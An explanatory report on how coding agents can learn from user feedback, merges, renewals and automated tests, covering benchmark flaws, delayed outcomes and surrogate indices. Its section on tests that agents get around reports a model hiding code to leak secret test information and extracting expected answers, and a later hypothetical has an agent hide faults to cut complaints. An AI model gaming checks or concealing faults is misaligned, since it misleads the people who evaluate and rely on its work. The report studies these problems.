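Praise is a risky signal to learn from. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users were praising the model to encourage it to go on. *WildReward* describes the opposite problem, in which users complain after a model correctly refuses a request. But refusals made up less than 3% of the responses Liu and colleagues sampled, so they can't account for most complaints.

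Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained two smaller models on the results. The table shows the scores for one, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short conversations written by people, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users.

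| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing the complaint to the stronger model gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones, below even the original model. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

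In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues got better results from WildChat with a method that needs no classifier or stronger model. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method computes how probable the model finds each word of that answer, first given only the request and then given the request and the objection. The words after "YES" are less probable given the objection, so training makes the model less likely to produce them in future.

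After training on about 14,000 conversations, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, mostly by one to three points. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but lost 1.2 on hard prompts in mathematics and coding. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from using WildChat follow-ups to rewrite unsatisfactory answers. Models can therefore learn from chat logs, but whether they learn the right thing depends heavily on the method. The evidence comes from benchmarks and chatbots, so it doesn't establish that later users complained less, or that the same methods work for an agent that takes fifty actions between messages.

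### Abandonment

A product records abandonment when a user sends nothing more, often after a fixed period of silence. Abandonment may indicate failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model annotate 100,000 WildChat conversations and found failures in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves.

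These numbers show that many failures end in silence. They don't establish that most users who leave silently do so after a failure, because the annotator looked for walkaways only in conversations it had already judged to be failures. Of all conversations, 63% have a single user message, and those users may have left because they had their answer. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. The high invisible share is weak evidence, because they used only single-message conversations, which have no later message where a user could complain.

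If the developer with the invoice bug closes the window after the agent's last message, the agent may have failed, it may have helped enough, or the developer may have stopped work for the day. The log entry is the same in all three cases, but other records can help tell them apart.

| Why the developer left | Likely signs beforehand | Likely signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | The developer reworded the same request, or an error remained | The developer writes the fix by hand or takes the bug to another tool |
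| The agent had helped enough | The tests passed | The developer commits the fix and moves on to other work |
| The day ended | The work was half done, with no complaint | The developer reopens the session the next morning |

Rewording a request is perhaps the most useful early sign that an assistant has failed. In an example from *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (2020), someone asks a restaurant-finding system for a postcode, asks again, gets another wrong response and says goodbye. The goodbye is polite, but the repeated question shows that the system failed. Later sessions are also useful evidence, because a problem often outlasts the session in which it appeared. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 52% of the sessions that followed a misaligned session in the same repository, compared with 34% of those that followed a clean one.

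A user's temperament also affects whether they leave early. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, impatient, sceptical or hurried users left early in 27% to 32% of sessions, while more tolerant users did so in 12% to 19%. In the sessions that ended early, agents were also much worse at keeping track of what the user had told them. An early departure can result from the user's temperament or the agent's poor tracking, and the departure alone doesn't show which.

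A company can also ask a random sample of users. *Bsmooth* (2016) did something similar for a search tool that guesses what an ambiguous term means and shows its guess as the default. Users who leave the default alone may agree with it or may not have bothered to change it. *Bsmooth* compared their choices with those of people who had to choose explicitly, and estimated that laziness biased choices toward the default by only about 5%. Most users who kept the default therefore agreed with it, but they could check the guess at a glance, which they can't do with half an hour's worth of code.

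Without such evidence, the outcome is unknown. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chatbot for buying advice. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant later message, and in the other 18, nobody said they had bought anything or given up. The study rightly does not report this as a conversion rate of 0%.

### Retention and renewal

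Retention means that a user comes back, and renewal means that a customer pays again. Of the four signals, these are the closest to what a company wants, because they bring in its revenue. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, was early to use retention to improve a language model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines day-30 retention as the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Measuring it takes at least 30 days, and each group of users has to keep the same chatbot throughout.

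Chai therefore used a faster proxy, the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation, which it could measure in about twelve hours. It trained a small model to predict, among other things, whether a user would reply to a given response. The chatbot then generated several candidate responses and sent the one this model scored highest. In randomized comparisons, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

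The proxy suits an app that people use for entertainment, but it would be a bad choice for a coding agent, because someone who wants a problem fixed would like the conversation to be short. In Google's data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral.

Whether developers return to a coding agent appears only weakly related to how the work goes. Nam and colleagues averaged each developer's sentiment over four weeks and checked whether that developer used the agent in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Noise in the sentiment scores lowers the correlation, but developers also stop using a tool because they change projects or find a better one.

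Renewals have even more outside causes. Price, competitors or the end of a budget year can decide them, and the manager who signs the contract may never have used the agent. Irvine and colleagues reported only differences between groups running at the same time, because the app's growth and changes to its interface also affected usage. Random assignment controls for such causes well, since both groups face the same prices, competitors and season. It can show that one version of an agent keeps more customers than another, but not which of its actions kept them.

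The developers in Google's sample had an average of 17 conversations each in nine weeks, or about 100 a year. At that pace, a firm's 50 developers would have about 5,000 conversations with the agent in the year before the firm made one yes-or-no decision about renewing.

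## Do rewards from automated tests predict what people accept?

A test result, like a merge or a friendly reply, is a proxy for whether people can use the code. Tests appeal to trainers because a test suite can finish in a minute, while a renewal decision comes once a year. But people reject some code that passes the tests and would accept some code that fails them.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the tests from the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its patch passes if the tests that failed before the fix now succeed and the ones that already succeeded still do. Training environments such as SWE-Gym use the same design, so their rewards probably have the same faults as the benchmark's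 tests.

### How reviewers judged code that passed

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgement twice. The first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

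| Problem found in review | Requests that failed the tests (11) | Requests that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns. Passing the tests was evidence that the code worked, but hardly any evidence about the other things a maintainer looks for. But four passing requests is a tiny sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

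In a second, larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even on this scale, maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The models' average score across all the problems was 24.2 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests (standard error 2.7).

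Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the issue, faults that the tests had missed. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

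When METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were still about half of those from the automated tests, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is limited, though, because the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review the way a human contributor would. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

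For these models, a pass predicted acceptance about as well as a coin toss. A failure seemed to predict rejection much better. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one problem.

### Tests that reject correct work

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) gives reason to doubt that a failed test means the code is wrong. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

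One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error before the tests check what the tool does. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one mathematical function. The tests check for all three, although the problem description covers only one. In both cases, the benchmark grades every patch using tests that were written to check one particular patch.

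The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model found hard. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark, still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated. METR's one case in 27 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it measures something narrower. A patch can fail a bad test and also be wrong, and weaker models mostly fail because they make real mistakes. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so bad tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

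OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

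The best models still passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too easy, but passing a test that requires an unstated detail takes luck or prior exposure to the answer. In the February audit, for example, GPT-5.2 added a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, and its reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

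Overly strict tests are also common in at least one training environment. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had two families of models audit 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks. To call a test too strict, a model had to write a patch that followed the description and run it to show that the test rejected the patch. The audit found such tests in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both families agreed on 963 of them. These counts still depend on the models' judgement that the patches were valid.

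Overly strict tests penalize correct work during training. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the invoice fix and six are correct, but the hidden test imports a function by a name that only two of the six happened to use. Those two score 1 and the other six attempts score 0, so the mean is 0.25. The two passing attempts get an advantage of +0.75, while the four other correct fixes get −0.25, the same as the two wrong ones. This trains the agent to guess the name used in the test without teaching it to distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

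### Tests that accept wrong work

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error, faulty patches that pass the tests. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

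In one problem, a program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it even though they didn't convert other values to text and would fail on a password stored as a number. The 19.8% could be somewhat high because some of the new tests may be too strict, although Yu and colleagues had a model loosen any that were tied to the reference solution.

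Even a patch that solves the problem can contain code that no test checks. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took passing patches from 18 recent models, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks could be removed without any test failing. Yet 89% of the removable blocks they probed further changed the program's behavior, for instance by raising an error on a slightly different input. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty additional changes.

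Human developers' patches contained slightly more removable code than the agents' did. Choosing a model by its test score won't reduce the amount of removable code. The share of tasks a model solved was unrelated to how much of its code was needed to pass the tests, and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the models that solved more tended to leave more removable code.

### Tests that agents get around

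An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. METR found so much of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not say how capable the model was. METR usually measures capability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For its June evaluation, METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
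|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in this setup. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.) If rewards are based only on test results, every successful cheat counts as a success, as in the table's last row, and training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

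Agents often pass automated tests by looking up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor in which a model reviewed another leading model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the published fix, mostly from the web. Scores fell once Cursor blocked most internet access and removed the projects' later history. A developer who found an existing fix for the invoice bug would be right to use it. But most real problems, unlike the benchmark's, have no published fix, so an agent rewarded for finding one learns a habit that fails at work.

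Some of these routes are easy to close. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. It also alters some public tests so that memorized answers fail. But Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that fixing the obvious leak exposed more tricks, and that no change to the benchmark could stop some of them.

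### What tests cover

Trainers accept these problems because tests are fast, cheap to run and unaffected by flattery. Tests aren't always consistent. Some of the original SWE-bench tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. But people are inconsistent too, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. A trainer who finds a bad test can also fix it and rescore every old attempt, which is impossible with a merge decision.

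Reviewers' inconsistency averages out over enough reviews, but a gap in the tests remains because the same tests score every attempt. The table shows where these gaps tend to be, using the invoice fix as an example. Its last column is a judgement about typical projects.

| Part of good work | In the invoice fix | Do tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior specified in advance | The listed customers get the right due date | Yes |
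| No damage elsewhere | The monthly report still works | Only where someone has already written a test |
| Intent | Invoices already sent stay as they were, as the developer assumed | Only if someone wrote the assumption down |
| Maintainability | A colleague can add a second currency later | Hardly, apart from automatic style checks |
| Effort saved | The developer spends less time than on a fix by hand | No |

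More elaborate checks can fill some of these gaps. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, in which project maintainers wrote down what would make them merge a change. The benchmark limits which files an agent may edit and how much it may change. It also runs the agent's own tests on the broken code, where they should fail. This check is useful because *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that most tests merged with agents' fixes for slow code also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave no evidence that the fixes worked.

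Maintainability is harder to check with automated tests. One FrontierCode task requires a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out, used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, so no test of behavior can detect the problem, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. FrontierCode uses a language model to grade many points of style and design against written criteria, which brings back some of the unreliability that tests were meant to avoid.

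It also takes a lot of time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. At that rate, an environment with as many tasks as SWE-Gym would take nearly 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work.

None of these checks measures effort saved, because the developer's time isn't recorded in the code. In its 2025 study, METR roughly estimated that a patch that passed the tests still needed 26 minutes of repair, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. That would save time, before counting the time needed to write the request, wait for the agent and work out what needs repair. The tasks came from an earlier METR experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

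## How long do outcomes take to arrive, and how does the delay limit learning?

Tests can score the invoice fix within a minute. The developer's reply, the merge, the revert and the renewal all come later, so a trainer has to wait to learn from them.

### From an hour to a year

The first signal to arrive is usually the user's reaction. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's agent, Composer, gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit because most interactions are still short.

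Merge decisions take longer and vary more. Nachuma and Zibran measured the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. The median was under 1 hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were much higher, at about 19 hours for Codex and upwards of 80 to 100 hours for the other two, because a minority of requests waited far longer than the rest.

Rahman and colleagues found that merged lines of code that were later changed went a median of 40 days before the first change, counting agent and human lines together. The wait for a renewal depends on the contract. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists in online experiments, mentions subscriptions that come up for renewal every 30 days. A business contract may run for a year.

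Cursor can release a new version of Composer, called a checkpoint, every five hours. The table compares the wait for each outcome with that five-hour interval. The last column assumes that a company waits for the outcome, spends four hours updating and testing the model, and only then starts the next round.

| Signal | Wait | Checkpoints released during the wait | Most rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
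| Reply to a Composer edit | Up to 1 hour | 0 | 1,752 |
| Merge decision, Devin | 9 hours (median) | 1 | 673 |
| Merge decision, Copilot | 13 hours (median) | 2 | 515 |
| Monthly renewal | Up to 30 days | 144 | 12 |
| First change to a merged line | 40 days (median, changed lines only) | 192 | 9 |
| Yearly renewal | Up to 365 days | 1,752 | Fewer than 1 |

The medians in the table understate how long it takes to collect most outcomes, since half take longer. A trainer who stops collecting merge decisions after 13 hours would miss the slower half of the decisions on Copilot's changes, which probably includes more of the large or disputed ones.

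### What the wait costs

A long wait limits how often a company can learn from the results of its own updates. Every five hours, the company can still train on whatever outcomes have just arrived from last month's work. But if today's update gives the agent a bad habit that shows up only in monthly renewals, the company may release another 144 checkpoints before it sees the first evidence.

The outcomes that do arrive also describe an earlier version of the agent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* why this matters for Tab, a Cursor model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The training method estimates how a small change in the policy's action probabilities would change the average reward. This estimate is correct only if the recorded actions came from the policy that the trainer is updating. After one update, the existing records come from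 the previous policy, so Cursor releases the new model to users and collects fresh data. The release and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

Suppose last month's agent ended 40% of its replies with a long summary that users disliked, and training has since cut this to 5%. Last month's outcomes still count against summaries, so a trainer who treats them as current will keep pushing the rate down, even though the remaining 5% may be the cases where a summary helps. Jackson and colleagues warn in their account of Composer that old data makes training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it stops helping. Reweighting the old records can correct part of the error, but this works less well the more the agent has changed.

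### Regret under delayed feedback

Theorists measure the effect of delay by how much it changes regret, which is the total reward the best single strategy would have earned on the same requests minus what the learner earned. If an agent would have solved 700 of 1,000 problems by always reproducing the bug first, but solved 640 because it had to discover that strategy gradually, its regret is 60.

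Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost depends on whether the world holds still. In a stochastic problem, each choice has a fixed distribution of outcomes, and every outcome is an independent draw from it. Their algorithm keeps a queue of late outcomes for each choice and runs an ordinary learning method inside it. When the inner method wants to try a choice, the algorithm gives it a stored outcome of that choice. If the queue is empty, the algorithm makes the choice in the real world until an outcome arrives. Any outcome of the same choice will do, because they all come from the same distribution. The result is a bound with two parts:

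expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + the sum over choices of (shortfall × most outcomes outstanding)

The shortfall is how much worse a choice is, on average, than the best one. The other factor is the expected maximum number of that choice's outcomes outstanding at once. If a company handles 1,000 requests a day and waits 30 days for each outcome, up to 30,000 outcomes can be outstanding. With two choices, one of which succeeds 5 percentage points less often, the delay adds at most 1,500 failed tasks in total, however many years the company goes on learning.

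In an adversarial problem, outcomes can change arbitrarily, as if an opponent picked them. An old outcome may not help predict the result of the same choice today, so the queue no longer works. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the outcome of one choice before making another. If up to 99 outcomes can be outstanding, this takes 100 copies, and each learns from a hundredth of the requests. Regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of requests, so each copy has a tenth of the regret that a single learner would have without delay. Across all 100 copies, the delay therefore multiplies total regret by ten.

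Joulani and colleagues did not prove that this was the best possible when a learner sees only the outcomes of its own choices, and Zimmert and Seldin (2019) improved on it in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*. They reached a regret of order √(kn) + √(D log k), where k is the number of choices, n the number of requests and D the sum of all the delays. Delay now adds a term here too, but with a constant delay, D grows in proportion to n, so the term keeps growing instead of staying fixed. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid growth of this kind.

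Real agents break several of the assumptions behind these results:

- **Fixed distributions.** People bring harder work to an agent as it improves, and the software it works on changes.
- **Delays unrelated to outcomes.** A crash can draw a complaint within minutes, while a good fix may leave no trace until the renewal, so the first outcomes to arrive are worse than average.
- **A short list of choices.** An agent can write practically any sequence of edits and commands.
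- **The same requests for every strategy.** The agent's earlier edits change the code it later works on, so another strategy would have faced different requests.

Because of these failures, the formulas can't usefully predict the regret of a real coding agent. The contrast between the two settings still suggests that a company can tolerate a delay in seeing an outcome if the same action will lead to the same result next month.

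### "Not reverted yet" is not "never reverted"

If a company merged the invoice fix yesterday, the absence of a revert is little evidence that the fix is good. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the observation ended before the event could happen. Rahman and colleagues' median of 40 days excludes lines that nobody had changed by the end of the study, which made up 72% of the agents' lines. The unchanged lines, agent and human together, had a median follow-up of 218 days, so the typical line lasts far longer than 40 days. Nachuma and Zibran's waiting times likewise exclude pull requests that were still open.

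Treating every case without a reported problem so far as a success produces wrong labels. People had changed 12.0% of Devin's lines within 14 days of merging and 38.0% by the end of the study. A trainer who labelled the lines after two weeks would have marked about two-thirds of that 38.0% as unchanged.

Survival methods avoid wasting data by keeping the unfinished cases. Suppose a company merged 50 agent fixes two months ago and another 50 one month ago. In the first month after merging, people reverted 5 fixes from each batch. In the second month, they reverted 9 of the 45 fixes left in the older batch. A simple count gives 19 reverts among 100 fixes, but half of those fixes were merged only one month ago.

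The Kaplan-Meier method, which Rahman and colleagues used to draw their survival curves, estimates survival separately for each month. In the first month, 90 of 100 fixes survived. In the second, 36 of the 45 fixes still under observation did. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, so the estimated chance of a revert within two months is 28%, not the 19% found by dividing the 19 reverts by all 100 fixes. Fixes too new to have a second month of data count only toward the first month's estimate. A trainer can use the same numbers to score a fix before the two months are over. A fix that has lasted one month would get 0.8 instead of 1, because people revert a fifth of such fixes in the following month.

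The calculation assumes that the newer fixes will do as well in their second month as the older ones did, which is doubtful for an agent that changes every five hours. The second month's estimate comes entirely from the old version of the agent, so it won't reflect any mistakes by the new version that take longer to surface.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A long delay matters less if an early event predicts the final result. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that sees an intermediate state immediately, such as whether a patch passed review, and the final result much later. The paper bounds the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed choice. If each state leads to the final result with a fixed probability, the bound depends on the number of possible states instead of the length of the delay, whenever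 the number of states is smaller. With two choices, three states and a delay of 1,000 requests, this makes the bound about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the link between state and result can change arbitrarily, the early information does not improve the bound.

*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives an example of a link that might hold steady. A book's popularity and number of downloads change from month to month, but the chance that somebody who downloads it will read it stays the same.

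Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, provide a method for estimating a late effect this way. It needs two sets of records. A company comparing two versions of an agent would have old records that contain both early signals and renewals, and a new experiment that so far contains only early signals. The company would then:

1. use the old records to fit a model that predicts renewal from the early signals and the customer's characteristics
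2. apply the model to every customer in the experiment, which gives each a predicted chance of renewal, the surrogate index
3. subtract the average index of the customers with the old version from that of the customers with the new one.

The difference equals the effect on renewals under three conditions. The company must assign customers to versions at random, at least among customers with the same known characteristics. Comparability requires that customers with the same characteristics and early signals have the same chance of renewing in the old records as in the experiment. Surrogacy, the most demanding condition, requires that the version aff ​ect renewal only through the early signals, so that once the company knows a customer's signals and characteristics, knowing which version they used doesn't help predict whether they renew.

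Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside offered the program to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040. Over 36 quarters (nine years), it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places, then tried to predict the Riverside result using only the first few quarters of Riverside data. The naive estimate in the table assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

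| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate is too high for years because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. The index corrects for this by using records from the other places to measure how well early employment predicts later employment. With only one quarter of data, the index is far too low because most of the effect hasn't appeared yet.

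Athey and colleagues had all nine years of data, so they could also check whether surrogacy and comparability held. With three quarters or fewer, people in the program still did better than their early records predicted, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points and could have been chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, as later employment was 1.1 points lower among Riverside residents than among people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate still came close, but much of its apparent precision comes from the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

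Hidden causes can also make surrogacy fail, even if the whole effect passes through the early signals (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). For example, customers with large budgets may both use an agent more and renew more often. The old records then make heavy use look more valuable than it is, and the index exaggerates the benefit of a version that increases use.

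### Training on the prediction

A surrogate index becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A misleading advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so its clicks don't predict purchases in the same way.

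An agent can cause the same failure. Suppose that in the old records 30% of customers complained, and 60% of those renewed, compared with 90% of the rest, for an overall renewal rate of 81%. Training on the index produces an agent that draws complaints from only 10% of customers, so the index predicts a renewal rate of 87%. But suppose the agent did this by describing the faults in its software less openly. The 20% of customers who have stopped complaining still have faulty software and still renew at 60%. The true renewal rate is still 81%, and the index is wrong because the old link between silence and renewal no longer holds.

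Athey and colleagues recommend using several early signals, because an advertisement that raises clicks may not raise the time people spend on the website. This helps, but reinforcement learning could still raise all the signals in the index together without improving the later outcome. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar problem with human optimizers. A company might notice that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and start sending a notification every seventh day, which would raise 7-day activity for a reason unrelated to 60-day activity.

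Results from online platforms are more encouraging. The workshop's participants agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found that the early value of the metric a company cares about is often as good a guide as an elaborate index. The exceptions tend to involve quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and ad-filled pages for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

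An agent whose faults take time to surface resembles Facebook's case more than a typical Netflix experiment. The 95% figure also comes from changes that people designed for other reasons and then measured, whereas training selects changes because they raise the measure. Some evidence suggests that a good index can guide decisions as well as measure them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing them by a surrogate index for 18-month revenue worked better than choosing them by their revenue in the first few months, which did no detectably better than the existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study's comparison with a policy trained on the true outcome had little statistical power.

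For a coding agent, a surrogate index therefore looks safer for comparing a few finished versions than for use as a reward. Either use requires checking the index against real renewals. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are valuable for this, and that an index works best on the same kinds of changes it was built from. A company that keeps changing its agent would have to repeat the check.

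### Will longer tasks give clearer feedback?

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They predict, without giving data, that feedback will become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Feedback will almost certainly become rarer, but verdicts could make up for that if they become accurate enough. Suppose a user's verdict is right 60% of the time on a short edit and 90% of the time on a finished task. The first beats chance (50%) by 10 points and the second by 40. The number of verdicts needed to detect a given improvement falls with roughly the square of this margin, so one verdict on a finished task is worth about 16 on short edits. If a five-hour task replaces 15 edits of 20 minutes each, the trainer learns about as much as before. If the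 verdict on the finished task is only 80% accurate, it is worth about 9 verdicts on short edits, and the trainer learns less than before.

Pull requests offer a partial test, because reviewers already judge a complete change, and their verdicts are not especially clear. Of the 30 unmerged requests that Nachuma and Zibran read, only 9 failed because the solution was incomplete, was incorrect or did not pass automatic checks. Longer tasks will also tend to produce larger changes, which reviewers merge less often, perhaps because they are harder to check.

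The prediction is more plausible when the goal is to learn whether the user got what they wanted. Someone who sees the corrected invoices can judge that better than someone who sees one edited function. A verdict on five hours of work is less useful for finding the mistake, since it covers hundreds of actions and may depend on one of them. Cursor could test its prediction by having engineers grade a random sample of short and long tasks without seeing the users' reactions, and then checking whether the grades agree more often with reactions to the short tasks or the long ones.

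## Which outcomes are never recorded, and how does that bias the rest?

Some outcomes are never recorded, no matter how long a company waits. Before the invoice fix can become training data, the developer has to give the bug to the agent instead of fixing it by hand, and has to use an account whose data the company may train on. The fix then has to leave a result, such as a commit, that someone can trace to the session. If the signal is a rating, the developer also has to give one. Some cases drop out at each step, and they may differ from the cases that remain.

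### Tasks that people keep for themselves

When developers do a task by hand, there is no record of how the agent would have done it. This can make a better agent look worse. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 10% of the tasks people give it are hard. Its recorded success rate is 86%. The next version succeeds at 92% and 60%, but people now trust it more, so half the tasks they give it are hard. The recorded rate falls to 76%.

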